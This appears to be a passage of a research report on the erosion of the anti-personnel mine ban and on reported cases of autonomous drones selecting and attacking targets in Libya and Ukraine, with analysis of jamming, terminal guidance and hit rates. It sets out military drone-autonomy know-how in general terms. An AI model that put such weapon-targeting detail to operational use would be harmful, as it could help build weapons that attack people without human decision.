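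The commanders' statements make it doubtful that the decisions were made because governments had learned something new about how useful mines are. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, thinks the governments want to show voters that they are acting, and asks how mines could stop drones. She may underrate the value of slowing infantry, and a ministry can reasonably change its mind as a neighbour's war goes on. But the plans are more than symbolic. Finland intends to start producing a million mines in 2028, and Polish production could begin as early as the end of 2026, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

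Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not allow a country to withdraw while it is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend" the treaty until the end of its war with Russia, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. A Ukrainian bill added the legal argument that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances, because Ukraine had joined the treaty relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

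The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replied that the treaty allows no suspensions or exceptions, and that its drafters wrote it with war in mind. This is the stronger legal argument, because the treaty forbids use "under any circumstances". But it is politically difficult to ask a country to do without mines while an army that lays them freely is invading it. Ukraine has since made and used new types, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped by drones.

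American policy loosened over the same period. In November 2024 the Biden administration announced it would give Ukraine anti-personnel mines, contradicting its own 2022 policy. In 2025 the Trump administration reversed limits on American use of these mines. Images from Iran suggest that US aircraft may have scattered mines in or near populated areas in March 2026. The images appear to show anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty would not prohibit even if the United States belonged to it.

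By November 2026 the treaty had 162 members, including Lebanon, which had joined during the reporting year in the middle of a conflict. The norm has survived, but the shame that enforced it has weakened. At least 22 members voiced concern about the European withdrawals, which the campaign called a relatively muted response. In 2024, 173 countries supported the General Assembly's resolution, and Russia voted against it. Price's violators hid or excused what they had done, but the five governments that left the treaty announced it in advance, followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure, and said they might need the weapon.

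### Blinding lasers, and what carries over

In 1995 states adopted another protocol to the CCW, banning laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army had fielded them. The ICRC considers the ban one of the most successful cases of humanitarian disarmament, and argues that full compliance was possible because nobody had to give up a weapon already in service. But armies may also have complied because they had never relied on blinding lasers and saw little need for them.

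Autonomous weapons meet some of the same conditions. Apart from mines, no major military has openly built its defences around an autonomous weapon for use against people, so a ban could still come before governments have large stocks they want to keep. It could also exclude anti-materiel weapons, as the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines do. The ICRC proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest, which would let navies keep Phalanx.

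The campaign against mines could also point to decades of injured civilians, whereas newer autonomous weapons have few reported victims and the facts are often in dispute. Mines were fairly easy to do without, at least in the judgement of the Latvian and Estonian commanders, but their governments still decided to allow them again when the threat from Russia grew. Giving up a drone that can keep attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio would probably weaken an army more. The ICRC blames the survival of mines on military powers' reluctance to renounce them before their potential adversaries do, and that reluctance should be at least as strong for these newer weapons.

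Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch is more hopeful. She argued in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* that when major powers object to a ban, other states can create a norm that those powers "eventually abide by". American mine policy up to 2022 fits that account fairly well, but American policy since 2024 does not, and Russian policy never has.

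Compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check than compliance with the mine treaty. Officials can count mines and watch engineers blow them up. The ICRC noted in 2021 that many remote-controlled weapons would need only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine to apply force autonomously. A laser built to blind people differs in design from a rangefinder, but an army could just as easily turn a drone that attacks trucks into one that attacks soldiers by loading a different target profile, and an inspector looking at the drone would see no change.

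## Reported attacks on people in Libya and Ukraine

Nobody has settled whether autonomous weapons have already found and killed people, in large part because a drone's software is hard to inspect after a strike, when the drone has usually blown itself up. Four reported cases come closest to showing that they have, one in Libya and three in Ukraine. All four rank as "reportedly used" on the ladder of evidence because no government has confirmed that its forces used such a weapon against people.

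| Case | Who says so | What anyone saw | Deaths | Who chose the target | Official admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | UN investigators | Kargu-2 drones in use, but no specific strike described | None stated | Unclear | Turkish officials deny it |
| Ukraine, 2023 | New Scientist, from the drone's maker | Reported attacks on vehicles | None reported | Software, reportedly | None known |
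| Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | A drone-maker who was not there | Bodies and a truck, afterwards | "A couple" of soldiers | Software, inside an area people chose | None |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Ukrainian officials, to The New York Times | Wreckage and readable code | Three civilians | People chose a petrol station, software the aim point | None known |

### Libya and the Kargu-2

The claim about Libya comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country for the Security Council. In early 2020, forces of the UN-recognised government, with Turkish weapons and advice, were driving the rival commander Khalifa Haftar's army back from Tripoli. The Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed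 to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a quadcopter weighing about seven kilograms that dives at its target and explodes.

The passage does not establish that killer robots had made their debut, although newspapers around the world took it that way. Because of the word "or", it is unclear whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary piloted drone made any given attack. The remark about programming describes how someone had set up the weapons. The Panel did not describe a particular strike in which the software picked the target, or give a place, time or victim for one.

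Connecticut Public (2021) noted at the time that the Panel also did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Some readers thought it had, because the next paragraph of the Panel's report contains the phrase "significant casualties". The Panel used the phrase for Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which the drones were destroying. An article from The Verge, which the ICRC reprints in its online casebook, applies it to his forces instead.

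The claim of autonomous attacks also has at most one publicly cited source, and that source is anonymous. The paragraph on the Kargu-2 ends with a footnote that reads only "Confidential source". Aviation Week took this footnote as the basis for the claim, but it directly follows a sentence about electronic jamming and may support only that sentence.

Turkish military sources told Gürcan (2021), writing for Al-Monitor, that Turkey's allies had used Kargu-2 drones in Libya several times. They said the drones flew to the target area by themselves, but operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack until the last moment, EurAsian Times reported. Ismail Demir, who ran Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied the attack but told reporters that Turkey could field such a capability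 if it wanted to, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*.

STM's own marketing was partly responsible for this. Its website described an autonomous mode in which the drone's algorithms identify the target, although its promotional films showed an operator picking the target and the drone performing only the dive. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher who helped publicize the Panel's passage, said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that the weapon could attack people autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had. He thought the only real question was whether an operator had decided to use that mode against people. His claim about what the drone can do relies largely on STM's own statements.

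Kargu-2s, then, probably attacked Haftar's forces, but it is uncertain whether software selected any of the targets. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* points out that more technical detail might not have resolved this. For example, if an operator had spotted a convoy and sent a drone after it, the drone could have attacked without a radio link and still have been semi-autonomous under the American directive.

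### The Saker Scout

In October 2023 New Scientist, citing the manufacturer, reported that a Ukrainian quadcopter called the Saker Scout was finding and attacking targets without human help. HuffPost Greece, covering the later Chasiv Yar test, recalled that the targets were vehicles, not infantry, and that nobody reported any deaths.

If the report is right, the Saker Scout was, like Harpy, a weapon against objects, though its attacks on vehicles may well have killed someone. The report also suggests that some Ukrainian units were willing to let software choose a target in 2023. That seems to conflict with the rule Ukrainian officials now describe, unless the rule came later or units were allowed to ignore it in trials.

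### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published the most detailed claim that autonomous drones have killed people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who founded the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, made the claim to journalists at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

By Kokhanovskyy's account, a military unit launched ten quadcopters toward the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, in which software searched a defined stretch of ground and attacked whatever it recognised. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), published by Tom's Hardware, quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The drones sent back no video and accepted no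 commands, so nobody could have called off an attack.

The unit later sent piloted drones to the area, where they found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". No footage shows the strikes, and that the quadcopters had killed the soldiers was inferred from what was on the ground afterwards.

People still decided where the drones could attack. As Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes it, a human allows the drones to attack anything they identify inside a certain area, but no longer decides whether to attack a particular person. Smith points out that this is easier to justify on a depopulated stretch of front, where a commander can assume that anyone moving is hostile, than in a city. If Kokhanovskyy described the software accurately, it did nothing to spare soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

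There are reasons to doubt the account. Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not oversee the test, so he was repeating what others had told him. Toggweiler, a journalist at the Swiss news site Watson, reported that the military did not comment. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, so he has a commercial interest in a story in which his software clears an area of enemy troops.

But he was describing something his government forbids, at an event its own embassy had organised, so he seems unlikely to have invented it. He also claimed a modest result for ten drones. The test probably happened, and the drones probably attacked something, but it is less certain that they selected people. A drone may have selected the truck while the soldiers were in or beside it, or artillery or a piloted drone may have killed them earlier.

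The claim became firmer as others repeated it. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) changed "a couple" of soldiers to two and treated Kokhanovskyy's statement as confirmation, though it added "if true". An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), called the deaths the "first confirmed instance" of their kind. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated. Both accounts rely on the same interview and add no witness or document. In August, Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, wrote more cautiously in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv had not confirmed the test and was unlikely to.

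The date of the test is also slightly uncertain. It was most likely in 2024, but nobody has specified the month. Kokhanovskyy said the test took place two years before he spoke, so Mako put it in about mid-2024, and AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* also gives 2024. However, Kokhanovskyy said it happened during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 the Russians were attacking Chasiv Yar. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal wrote of "one of" Ukraine's counteroffensives, which could mean a local counterattack.

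### What Ukraine's rule forbids

Kokhanovskyy said his technology had not gone into wider use because the Ministry of Defence bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Others at the event described the rule differently. Glavcom reported that the government requires a person to help identify and confirm the target, but allows AI to do much of the work before that. HuffPost Greece and Mako describe a ban on using AI in the final stage of intercepting a target.

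The ban on AI in the final stage more plausibly covers the decision to attack than the steering of the drone, since a literal ban would outlaw terminal guidance, which Ukrainian units use every day. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of a drone regiment in Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, made the same distinction. He told New Scientist that his unit's drones can lock on to a target, track it and guide themselves over the last metres, but that the unit does not use drones that select and strike targets without an operator. He added that Ukraine follows the laws of war and takes great care to avoid civilian deaths.

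Polozhukhno's statement does not contradict Kokhanovskyy's. Polozhukhno had no part in the test and was describing what his unit does now. Mako similarly summarises the official position as being that Ukraine does not field weapons that can select and engage targets without human involvement. A government can say this truthfully after a single trial, because testing a weapon once is not the same as fielding it.

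None of these accounts quotes the rule, names the order that contains it or gives its date, so it is unclear whether the rule already applied in 2024, whether it exempts tests, and what happens to a commander who breaks it. The rule seems to cover more than attacks on people, since Kokhanovskyy says his new interceptors, which hunt other drones, also need a person at the last step. It therefore probably reflects, in part, a fear of malfunctions and friendly fire, and not only a belief that machines should not kill people.

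Kokhanovskyy, who wants the rule relaxed, said that officials were discussing the possibility with arms companies.

### What would count as proof

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot, who often records it, so a unit can later check what the pilot saw and when he chose to strike. A drone that cuts its link leaves no such record. Mako warns that without operator logs and video, it is harder to check whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible for it, and easier for a government to deny it.

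To prove that an autonomous weapon attacked a person, an investigator would have to show that the drone hit that person, that no operator was steering it, and that software picked the target. Footage of bodies filmed afterward proves none of these, especially on a battlefield where many other weapons are killing people. Footage of the same ground shortly before the drones arrived would help show whether the soldiers were still alive. Footage of the attack itself would be better still. The quadcopters near Chasiv Yar could not transmit, but their design would not have prevented a piloted drone from filming them from a distance.

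Showing that nobody was steering the drone requires different evidence, such as radio monitoring or a wreck with no antenna. The choice of target is the hardest part to establish. An investigator would need the drone's computer, with its target profile and settings intact, or the unit's orders and testimony from the soldiers who launched the drone. A drone that hits its target usually destroys its computer, so the best evidence tends to come from drones that fail to explode.

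### Zaporizhzhia and other cases since June 2026

Investigators recovered much of this evidence in Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian city where a Russian Molniya drone killed three people near a petrol station on 6 July 2026. According to Meduza's (2026) summary of a New York Times investigation, the drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Several failed to explode, and their small Nvidia computers were unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine the terrain images the drones used to navigate and the code showing which kinds of object they had been trained to attack.

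Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computers were its own. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using autonomous targeting, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but their article does not show the remains of the one that killed the three people. The city's defenders do act as if they believe their own findings. They have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

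Russian operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to find a propane tank. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

It is debatable whether the drone fully selected its own target. If the operators chose the station and the software chose only which part of it to hit, the drone might count as semi-autonomous under the American directive. However, the Ukrainian news site Censor.net reports that the software could also recognise petrol stations. If the drone could have turned toward a different station, or toward tanks elsewhere, it would be autonomous under the description agreed in Geneva, which is based on what a weapon can do.

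Neither Zaporizhzhia nor Chasiv Yar is a clear case of software selecting and attacking people. There is physical evidence that software selected what to hit in Zaporizhzhia, but the victims were bystanders. Near Chasiv Yar, software reportedly sought out soldiers to attack, but no physical evidence supports that report.

Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in July 2026, said later that month that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said it attacked fuel stores and military equipment and that no civilians died. This is the closest to an official admission in any of the Ukrainian cases, though Fedorov had already left office and the targets were objects, not people. Tom's Hardware reports the Crimean tests in the same sentence as the claim that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers autonomously in 2024. If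 Fedorov said that too, a former minister has backed up Kokhanovskyy's account. But the website could equally be repeating its own June report, and Meduza and Censor.net attribute only the Crimean tests to him.

Reports from the autumn also concern objects rather than people. In November 2026 the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, cited Ukrainian intelligence on Russian long-range drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose their targets. No report since June describes a weapon that picked out a person. On 25 August, the day after The New York Times published its findings on Zaporizhzhia, the United Nations was still warning that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target and kill people on their own (Associated Press, *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target*, 2026). That wording implies that this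 had not yet happened.

### Two years of silence

If the Chasiv Yar test happened as Kokhanovskyy described it, a unit used a weapon that finds and attacks people, nobody mentioned it for two years, and the army apparently never did it again. Richard Price's work on chemical weapons suggests one explanation, that people hide what they expect others to condemn. Polozhukhno also insisted on an operator and appealed to the laws of war, which fits this explanation.

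Ordinary military secrecy explains the silence about equally well, and the test may also have been disappointing. Anthony King, who studies war at the University of Exeter, told New Scientist that fighting under human control is still both more effective and more ethical. Mistakes are another concern, because a drone that kills the wrong person in Ukraine will usually kill a Ukrainian.

Kokhanovskyy ended the silence himself by volunteering the story to reporters. He did not excuse the test as a reprisal or a desperate measure, and he called for looser rules. A month earlier Fedorov, then still defence minister, had told The New York Times that only autonomous weapons could guarantee the world's security, and compared them to nuclear weapons in their power to protect the countries that have them. Some commanders resisted his plans for robotic warfare, according to the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg,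 which carried the article. Their objection was practical rather than moral, since the plans seemed remote from the reality of muddy trenches.

Turkish reactions to the UN Panel's report in 2021 were similarly mixed. Officials denied that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own targets, while pro-government newspapers celebrated the report as proof of how advanced the country's arms industry had become. Their praise suggests that these newspapers did not feel bound by a taboo against weapons that choose their own targets.

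On this evidence, the silence about Chasiv Yar only slightly supports the idea of a taboo, and the openness since then is evidence against a strong one. Nina Tannenwald's method would require a record of what the unit and the ministry said to each other when they decided not to repeat the test. That record would be evidence of a norm if it showed that they worried about how it would look or thought it wrong, but not if it showed them complaining that ten drones had achieved very little.

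There are still signs of caution about targeting people. Fedorov spoke freely about the tests in Crimea, where the targets were fuel and equipment. In September 2026 he announced a private venture that aims to have a humanoid robot kill an enemy soldier within six months, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*. The promotional video shows robots fighting in trenches, but the narrator says people control them from a safe distance.

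## Cheap attack drones and the jamming of their radio links

Pilots often lose contact with an attack drone just before it reaches its target, which gives armies a reason to automate more of the attack. Most short-range attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target while watching the view from the drone's camera through goggles. One radio signal carries the video to the pilot, and another carries the pilot's commands to the drone. If jamming or terrain cuts these signals, the drone usually crashes or misses.

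These drones are cheap and easy to make. The Polish research centre OSW (2025) found that Ukraine's leaders see them as a way to offset Russia's superior artillery and Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. An army short of both artillery and soldiers wants more of its drones to hit their targets and fewer people needed to fly them.

### How pilots lose control

A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal by broadcasting a strong signal on the frequencies the drone uses. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank report from March 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that Russia uses portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres, and larger transmitters to disrupt much wider areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded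 Ukraine's drone forces, said Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones too.

Even without jamming, a pilot may lose the link to a drone as it dives behind a hill or a building, because the radio signal needs a fairly clear path. A working link can also lag by two to three seconds, long enough for a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour to move 33 to 50 metres from where the pilot is steering.

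### From fibre-optic cable to automatic search

Engineers have responded in four main ways, and only the last takes the choice of target away from the pilot.

| Response | Who selects the target | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Pilot | Jamming has no effect, but a broken cable usually means a lost drone |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot, before the final approach | The drone continues to the chosen target and nobody can call it off |
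| Software that proposes targets | Pilot, often from the software's suggestions | Same as above if the pilot has already chosen; otherwise no attack |
| Search of an area | Software, within limits a person has set | The drone keeps searching and attacks whatever fits its target profile |

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it, which carries video and commands as light. Jammers cannot disrupt this link, hills do not block it, and no radio signal gives away the pilot's position. The pilot chooses the target and can change course until impact. However, the drone has to carry the cable, cannot fly farther than the cable reaches, and may snag it on trees or wreckage.

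A drone with terminal guidance needs its radio link only until the final approach. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes a module called Underdog that adds this capability to other companies' drones. As The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) explains, the pilot flies the drone close to the target, picks an object on the screen and approves the attack. The module then steers the drone into it. A portable jammer with a range of 300 metres is little use against a drone that locked on from farther away. Early versions of Underdog could lock on from 400 metres, and by the summer of 2025 the range was 2,000 metres.

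In a trial that the newspaper's reporter watched, an unarmed drone repeatedly chased a moving car through its turns until the pilot took back control at the last moment. Conditions were easy, with slow speeds, daylight and a single vehicle in open country. The module also could not distinguish friend from enemy, so when the pilot turned the drone around, he could have locked it on to the van he was sitting in.

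At longer ranges, the last human decision comes earlier. At 70 miles an hour, about the top speed of these small drones, a drone covers 400 metres in 13 seconds but needs more than a minute to cover 2,000. In that minute a soldier could surrender or a civilian could walk up to the target, and nobody could stop the strike if the link had failed. The weapon still counts as only semi-autonomous under the American directive.

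Software that proposes targets changes how pilots choose them. ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on that CSIS examined, can recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and lock on to them from a kilometre away. Other systems draw coloured squares around possible targets on the pilot's screen, often before the pilot has noticed them. The pilot still selects the target, but drawing a square around a figure beforehand makes automation bias more likely.

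A drone selects its own target when it searches an area and attacks something that no person has picked. The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian software company, told The New York Times that its quadcopters can attack Russian soldiers with or without a person in the loop. While the radio link works, a remote pilot can abort an attack that the software has selected. When the link fails, he said, the drones could hunt without a pilot. The newspaper could not establish whether this was happening. Such attacks would break Ukraine's rule that a person must confirm the target.

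With a fallback of this kind, the person supervising the drone can go from on the loop to out of the loop whenever an enemy jams the link, without anyone deciding during the flight to hand over control. The important human decision is the earlier one to leave the fallback switched on.

X-Drone has also experimented with facial recognition for finding and killing particular people. A person would name the target and the software would search for them. The American directive would probably class such a drone as semi-autonomous because an operator had selected an individual target, although attacking the right person would still depend on the software recognising the right face.

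Automatic search has also been tested outside Ukraine. In a September 2026 test, a Swedish drone with NATO backing chose a target and bombed it within an area that people had drawn on a map, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that by June 2026, AI-guided drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming cut off the pilot. But apart from the Chasiv Yar test and the reported Saker Scout attacks, accounts of Ukrainian practice mostly describe a person choosing the target and software completing the strike.

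### How much terminal guidance helps

The most widely used figures come from interviews conducted by CSIS. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that ordinary FPV attacks succeed about 10 to 20 percent of the time, and attacks with terminal guidance about 70 to 80 percent, but CSIS did not measure these rates. CSIS also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which is correct only if the starting rate is about 20 percent. From 10 percent, the improvement would be seven- to eightfold.

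Pilot skill also matters, but operators told CSIS that even very good pilots hit only 30 to 50 percent of the time. Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control, which is hard to reconcile with that hit rate. The two groups may have meant different things by accuracy. CSIS notes that guidance software will probably hit a tank or a trench somewhere, while a good pilot with a clear picture can aim for the weakest part of the armour.

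Manufacturers and governments have published similar results. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, an American-made drone, claims a direct-hit rate of over 70 percent with terminal guidance. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, tested guidance systems from seven companies. According to Censor.net's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026), each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and attack it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required at least two hits in three attempts.

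A system that hit three times out of four would pass this test about 84 percent of the time, so six passes out of seven are roughly what we would expect from the CSIS figures. But the sample is tiny, and targets are easier to hit on a test range than on a battlefield.

The test also shows how target selection by software can go unnoticed. According to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), the drone had to lock on to the vehicle by itself. If so, software selected the target, which is easy when a range has only one vehicle on it. The ministry said that a human decides on use, which could mean that a person approves each target or only that a person decides to launch the drone.

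A hypothetical example shows why armies want this software. Suppose a unit sends out 100 drones, and 60 of them lose their link and miss. Half of the other 40 hit, so the unit scores 20 hits. Now suppose software takes over when the link fails, and 40 percent of those 60 drones hit. That adds 24 hits, raising the total to 44 with the same number of pilots and drones.

Most of this gain may not require the software to select a target. Suppose that in 40 of the 60 failed flights, the pilot had locked on to a target before losing the link. Terminal guidance alone would turn 16 of those into hits, for a total of 36. Automatic search is needed only for the other 20 flights, where it would add 8 hits, or 4 useful ones if half were on decoys or wrecks. As lock-on ranges grow, more pilots will choose a target before the link fails, and automatic search will add less.

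The example also suggests that preventing misses caused by jamming cannot fully explain the CSIS figures. To reach an overall rate of 75 percent, the software would have to turn 55 of the 60 failed flights into hits. If the interviewees are right, terminal guidance must also improve attacks in which the link holds, presumably by correcting for lag and pilots' mistakes. The failure rate also keeps changing. In trials in May 2026, some FPV drones hit targets under jamming at ranges of up to 25 kilometres, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*.

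### Cost, numbers and the shortage of pilots

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its terminal guidance module costs around $50 to $100. Even if a $100 module only doubled a drone's hit rate, it would lower the cost per hit for any drone costing more than $100. CSIS reports that units with these systems often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

The number of AI-enhanced drones has grown quickly from a small base. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By the end of 2025 NORDA Dynamics alone had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules, and X-Drone had supplied more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. X-Drone's figure comes from its founder and covers weapons that attack fuel tanks and radars, so it does not show how many could hunt people. The Ukrainian defence ministry's *Ministry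 of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold between January and September 2026. Without the starting number, the share of all strikes that were AI-guided is unclear.

The shortage of soldiers, like jamming, is a reason to make drones more autonomous. CSIS found that pilots can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day, so units depend less on experts. But each pilot still flies one drone at a time, and more than 20 minutes may pass between launch and final approach, so when many Russian soldiers advance at once, some escape between attacks.

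Another Ukrainian company, Sine Engineering, makes software that lets one person launch dozens of drones, send them to an area and keep them hovering there. In training, pilots then took over individual drones and flew the attacks by hand. The number of pilots therefore limits how many drones can attack at once. This limit would exist even without jamming, so a better cable or radio would not remove it, but letting the software select targets would.

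### What is documented about four drones

The Bumblebee is a quadcopter from Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In one attack near the Russian border, a pilot called Lipa sent a Bumblebee after jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. He and his navigator compared the camera picture with a map, agreed on the building where they believed an enemy drone team was hiding, and handed control to the drone. It lost its radio link on the way down but still hit the building's wall. It was unclear whether anyone inside was hurt.

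The Bumblebee's role in target selection is the best documented of the four. Its software highlights foot soldiers, bunkers and vehicles, and a person chooses among them. A source close to the company told the defence publication Janes that the drone was "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*). Ukrainian pilots told The New York Times the same thing. The software can already pick out soldiers, so a person still chooses the target more because of the maker's policy than because of a technical limit. Schmidt has said that a weapon that decided on its own "would be terrible".

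Pilots have also used Bumblebees to lay mines. After three drones attacked a Russian howitzer in a bunker, another Bumblebee scattered ten small anti-personnel mines around it. Under the ICRC's definition, each mine was an autonomous weapon, but the drone was not, because a person aimed it.

The same company makes the Hornet, a larger fixed-wing drone that costs $6,000 and can fly more than 100 kilometres, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

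**V2U.** There is a stronger case that Russia's V2U selects its own targets than there is for any other drone in this group. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that the drone's key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025). Russian forces were then using it on the Sumy front, in north-eastern Ukraine. They reportedly flew it in groups of two to about six (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025).

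The Ukrainians had recovered the drone's camera and Nvidia computer, which are good evidence that it could run image-recognition software but weaker evidence of what that software did, since the same parts can help a drone navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that a V2U with well-trained software could find and attack Ukrainian forces on its own, but that this assessment probably involves "a lot of nuance". The same month, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

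In September 2025 Ukrainian media reported that V2U drones with no control link had attacked people at a market. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) collects these reports and treats the autonomy as established, but adds no evidence of its own. Without a control link, the drones could have picked their targets using software or flown to a location that Russian operators had entered before launch. The V2U therefore belongs on the "reportedly used" rung. There is better evidence for its hardware than for its software having chosen the victims.

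**Shahed-type drones with AI.** The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed drone that Russia uses in large numbers against Ukrainian cities. The basic model flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so people choose where it will hit. It has no pilot, so jamming a pilot's radio link doesn't affect it, but jamming satellite navigation can send it off course.

A camera and AI software could keep such a drone on course by matching the terrain below with stored images, steer it precisely into a building that planners had chosen, or let it look for its own target. Only in the last case would the drone select the target instead of a person. Conflict Armament Research, a private group that investigates weapons, has found AI-enhanced systems in downed Russian drones, but The New York Times' brief account of its work does not specify whether these included Shahed-types. Ukrainian intelligence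 cited by the Molfar institute alleges that Russian long-range drones select their own targets, though these targets are objects, not people.

The United States copied the Shahed-136 to make its own cheap one-way attack drone, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS). CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) announced the first LUCAS squadron in the region. On 28 February 2026 the United States confirmed that it had used the drone in combat for the first time, in strikes on Iran. The wider operation's targets included command centres, air defences, launch sites and airfields, according to Defense News' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026).

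LUCAS has been fielded and acknowledged as an attack drone, but not as one that selects its own targets. Defense News called it "autonomous", which may mean only that it can fly without a pilot. Two weeks into its use, The Washington Times (2026) described the role of AI in the final decision to strike as an open question. Planners can choose an airfield or a headquarters from a map long before launch, so a drone attacking one doesn't need to select a target. Automatic search would be much more useful against a target such as a mobile missile launcher, which may have moved by the time the drone arrives.

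### Why armies may still want a person to choose

Fibre-optic drones weaken the argument that jamming makes autonomy unavoidable. As long as the cable reaches the target and does not snag, a unit can attack through heavy jamming and keep a person in full control. The case for automatic search is stronger at long range, in woods and towns, and when a commander wants to fly more drones than there are pilots.

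Decoys are another difficulty. Both armies put out dummy equipment and camouflage their real equipment. CSIS reports that AI can sometimes detect these tricks better than a person can, but that decoys confuse both software and operators, so engineers have to keep retraining the software. A wrecked tank also has much the same shape as a working one. A pilot who has been watching the area may know that the tank is already destroyed, but software that matches shapes could send drone after drone into it.

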